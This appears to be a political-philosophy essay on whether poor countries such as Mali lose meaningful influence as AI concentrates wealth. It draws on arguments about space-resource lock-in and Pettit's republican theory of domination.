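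Mali is a much better example of a country with little to lose. Gold brings in roughly 80% of its export revenue, and Mali's diplomacy does not affect the world price of gold. The World Bank lends to the poorest countries mostly by formula, which leaves little room for diplomacy. Income per person is about $1,000 a year and nearly one child in ten dies before the age of five, so cheaper medicines and a doubling of income would transform people's lives. Mali's government could probably not win anything by diplomacy that would help Malians as much.

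Still, even Mali can refuse terms on its own territory. During a long dispute over taxes and ownership, its military government arrested employees of Barrick, a Canadian company and one of the world's largest gold producers, and seized about three tonnes of its gold. In November 2025 Barrick agreed to settle, reportedly for about $430 million, close to 2% of Mali's GDP. Mali could do this regardless of its share of world output, because the mine was in Mali, the government had soldiers there, and no stronger state was willing to step in for the company.

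Mali could keep that kind of power even if its share of world output fell sharply, but could lose it abruptly if a stronger state decided Malian minerals were worth an intervention. Whether Malians benefit from the $430 million depends on the country's rulers.

### What a small amount of influence can protect

One objection is that a small amount of influence may protect something vital. Ethiopia's influence at the IMF would do this if its director there could soften the conditions of its loan. India's representation ratio at the IMF is also low, but India last borrowed from the IMF in the early 1990s, so it probably loses little from having a low ratio.

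Some of the most valuable influence also comes simply from being a state. Every WTO member can withhold its consent, and a coalition of mostly weak countries used this power to get what it wanted on medicines. UN membership has also protected small states, since almost no member has permanently lost its independence to a conqueror. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition authorised by the Security Council drove it out within seven months. By contrast, hardly any government had recognised East Timor when Indonesia invaded, and Indonesia stayed for 24 years.

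One reply is that rules and other countries' interests protect weak countries. The United States, for example, did not want Iraq to control Kuwait's oil. A weak country doesn't rely on its own influence for this protection, so it wouldn't lose the protection merely by becoming weaker. That seems right as long as powerful states still find the rules worth keeping, which they might not in a much more unequal world.

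Another reply is that governments choose what to protect with the influence they have. A military ruler with little influence might save it for getting weapons and bodyguards from a foreign patron. That influence would then be vital to him but to hardly anyone else.

The comparisons between small and large states also count against the objection, since people in weak countries would presumably live worse if a little more influence protected so much. But influence may work like insurance. If each year brings a 1% chance of a crisis in which some influence saves a country 10% of that year's income, that influence is worth an average of 0.1% of income a year. This is far too little to notice in growth figures, yet the country has about a 40% chance of needing it at least once in 50 years. Statistics from decades when trade stayed mostly open are a poor measure of what influence is worth when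 trade closes.

### If the loss never ends

Even if Tax Geek's claim holds for the next 10 to 20 years, countries that fall behind in that time might never catch up.

How much worse a permanent loss is than a temporary one depends on how much weight one gives the future. An economist who discounts the future at 4% a year would value a yearly loss of 1% of income at about 14% of one year's income if it lasted 20 years and 25% if it lasted forever, so permanence would less than double the harm. But someone who thinks people in the distant future matter as much as people today would find a permanent loss incomparably worse, and most of those who write about this risk take that view.

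Davidson's essay for Forethought describes one way a temporary lead could become permanent. A country that used AI to outgrow the rest of the world would eventually run out of technology to discover and stop growing, and the others would then catch up. The leading country could prevent this by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country able to collect the rest could multiply its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. If it had 90% of world output and took 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, it would keep them after the others had matched its technology.

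In that version, countries take resources in proportion to their output, so their existing shares stay the same. Davidson also considers a version in which the leading country takes nearly everything, for example if a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the resources. Other countries would see this coming and might try to stop it, though the leader might calm them with a believable promise to respect their sovereignty. Davidson doesn't try to settle whether the leader could take such a disproportionate share.

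Existing rules offer weak countries some protection. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but it doesn't clearly forbid them to keep what they extract there. Powerful countries can also decline to join such agreements. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals of the deep seabed are the common heritage of mankind, and an international authority is supposed to share the proceeds with poor countries in mind. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law.

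Space is one route to a broader danger called lock-in. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, uses the term for a situation in which who holds power, or which ideology dominates, stays fixed indefinitely, perhaps for billions of years. No ruler has achieved this, because rulers die, new generations want different things, governments can't watch everybody, and droughts and shortages upset their plans. Karnofsky argues that advanced technology could remove each of these obstacles. His clearest example is a society of digital people, where the computers running the society could restore an earlier copy of it whenever something important changed.

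He thinks competition between societies is harder to remove, because even a perfectly stable state could fall to an outside attack. But competition might end if the first country to build a sufficiently advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' head start, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack. Only the second of these involves negotiation, and Mali would probably not be included.

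The philosopher William MacAskill develops the last possibility in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first can keep them. If they were allocated first come, first served, they would go to whoever was most powerful at the time, and in an auction they would go to whoever was richest. He expects the race for them to start surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up research, since a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output could send small probes to every star in the Milky Way.

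MacAskill also explains why the next 20 years could matter even if none of this technology exists by then. A world government that can keep itself in power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. The point of no return would come long before anyone had the means to hold power forever. Countries that lost their influence early would have no say in arrangements that later became permanent.

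A natural reply is that shares would stop mattering in a world that rich. If total output grew a billionfold and Mali's share of it stayed at 0.02%, Malians would have 200,000 times as much as the whole world produces today. Even if people's power fell to a ten-thousandth of its former level, a 100,000-fold rise in income would leave them better off under the formula above unless b exceeded 1.25.

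But Mali has no rockets, so it might have no share at all, and even a billionfold increase would then leave it with nothing. Malians could still receive plenty as a gift, or buy it very cheaply, but they would depend forever on the goodwill of whoever owned the resources. Abundance also wouldn't help anyone who wanted a say in how the world was run, and if a cruel or intolerant government had secured permanent control, its generosity with material goods might not be much comfort.

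All of this is speculative. Davidson says his conclusions are tentative, and Karnofsky is far from confident about lock-in, which he calls one of the less developed parts of his case. Both also consider AI well beyond what Tax Geek assumes, so the danger they describe is mostly outside the original claim. But if they are even partly right, developing countries' influence matters most now, while the rules for AI and space are still undecided. Karnofsky notes that some kinds of lock-in could be good, such as permanent protection for human rights. Weak countries would have reason to want such guarantees in writing before the gap became too wide.

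### Power that nobody uses

Leicht worries that countries in the permanent periphery would be "subject to the whims and wishes of the powerful", however well their people lived. Some philosophers think this subjection is a harm in itself, even if the powerful never treat those countries badly.

The idea goes back to Roman republicans, and Philip Pettit is its best-known modern defender. In geopolitique.eu's 2024 interview *What Is Republicanism?*, he explains it with the example of a slave whose master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only because his master allows it, and the Romans did not call that freedom. A citizen is free because the law protects his most important choices, whatever anyone else would prefer.

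*The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit, 2016) defines a person as free in a choice when no one else has the power to interfere in it without that person's permission or control. If others have that power but don't use it, the person is only lucky, and can't count on being left alone if they turn hostile. Pettit considers people protected enough when they can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. He argues by the same reasoning that the subjects of a kindly colonial government would not be a free people, even if it protected them very well from one another, because nothing would force it to continue.

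He then extends the idea to relations between states. In his view, a government should not dominate its people, and other states, international bodies and multinational companies should not dominate that government. Laborde and Ronzoni argue in *What is a Free State?* that globalisation gives states and companies new kinds of unchecked power, and that people who live in a dominated state are themselves exposed to domination.

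Access to AI already provides an example. Few Kenyans can have suffered much when an American ban cut them off from Claude Fable 5 for less than three weeks in June. But on Pettit's view, they were subject to American power before the ban and still are, because officials in Washington could cut them off again and Kenyans have no say.

A company could also hold such power. Davidson thinks it unlikely, but "strikingly plausible", that a single AI company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need to gain a monopoly on frontier AI, then build factories and robots before losing it. If it began with $1 trillion of physical capital that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson thinks its capital probably wouldn't double that fast. Such a company would answer to its shareholders and perhaps to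 one government, and Kenyans would have no vote in either.

People sometimes accept a material loss to govern themselves. In 1958 France let its African colonies choose between joining a French-led community and becoming independent immediately without French help. Only Guinea chose independence, with about 95% of the vote, and France promptly withdrew its officials and aid. Guineans may have expected to be richer in the long run, so the vote doesn't measure how much they valued self-government. Bermudians, who were already rich, rejected independence by nearly three to one in 1995.

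A common reply is that only individuals' lives count, and that states can't suffer. Pettit agrees that individuals are what ultimately matter, but disagrees with his critics about whether a power that is never used harms anyone. Two versions of Malawi could have the same incomes, health and safety for 50 years, while in one of them people owe all this to a foreign government's continuing goodwill. Someone who cares only about how people's lives go would say that neither is worse, whereas Pettit would say that people in the dependent Malawi are less free.

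In practice the two would rarely turn out so alike. A government that depends on another's goodwill tends to guess what the other wants and do it, as many countries seem to have done when they followed their main trading partner on genetically modified crops. Its people also face a higher risk that the goodwill will run out. Any estimate of welfare should include these ordinary harms. Whether dependence is also a harm in itself is a moral question that no data could settle.

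A more practical difficulty is that a state strong enough to resist foreigners may dominate its own people. Guinea's first president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, ruled as a dictator until he died in 1984, and thousands of people died in his prisons. In work that *The Domination of States* (Gädeke, 2016) discusses, Pettit writes that it "would be madness" to treat the independence of an oppressive state as an ideal. He holds that only states that can properly speak for their people have a claim against outside domination. These states need not be full democracies, but they must be able to provide basic services and must not be oppressive.

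Mali would probably meet neither condition. Army officers took power there in 2020 and again in 2021, and the state provides few services across much of the north. By Pettit's standard, its people have a claim against domination from abroad even though its government doesn't.

Gädeke thinks this excuses powerful states too easily. She argues that even people with a bad government have the power to replace it and set up a different kind of state, and that a foreign state that controls their country controls that power too. For example, foreign backing made the CIA's Cold War clients harder for their own citizens to remove. She also rejects the idea that outside domination can make up for oppression at home. A foreign state might help by forcing a dictator to free his prisoners, but domination is a lasting relationship, and the stronger state can do as it pleases the following year. She would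 recognise every state as a member of the international order without ignoring what it does to its own people.

Domination also comes in degrees, depending on how easily the stronger party can interfere. If AI made the United States several times as rich relative to India, punishing India for an unwelcome policy would cost Americans proportionally less, and Indians would lose some of their independence. For Mali the change might be slight, just as a slave whose master can already do anything to him doesn't become much less free when the master gets richer. So this objection, like the threshold, applies most strongly to countries that still have something to lose, though a republican would add that familiarity doesn't make Mali's present position less unjust.

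Stronger national governments may not be the only remedy. *Free states for free citizens!?* describes a split between republicans, who want international institutions that states control, and cosmopolitans, who would share power more widely, in some cases through a world federation. A federation could in principle protect Malians from both their own government and foreign ones. But the most powerful states would have to accept its authority, and they would have less reason to do so the further ahead they were.
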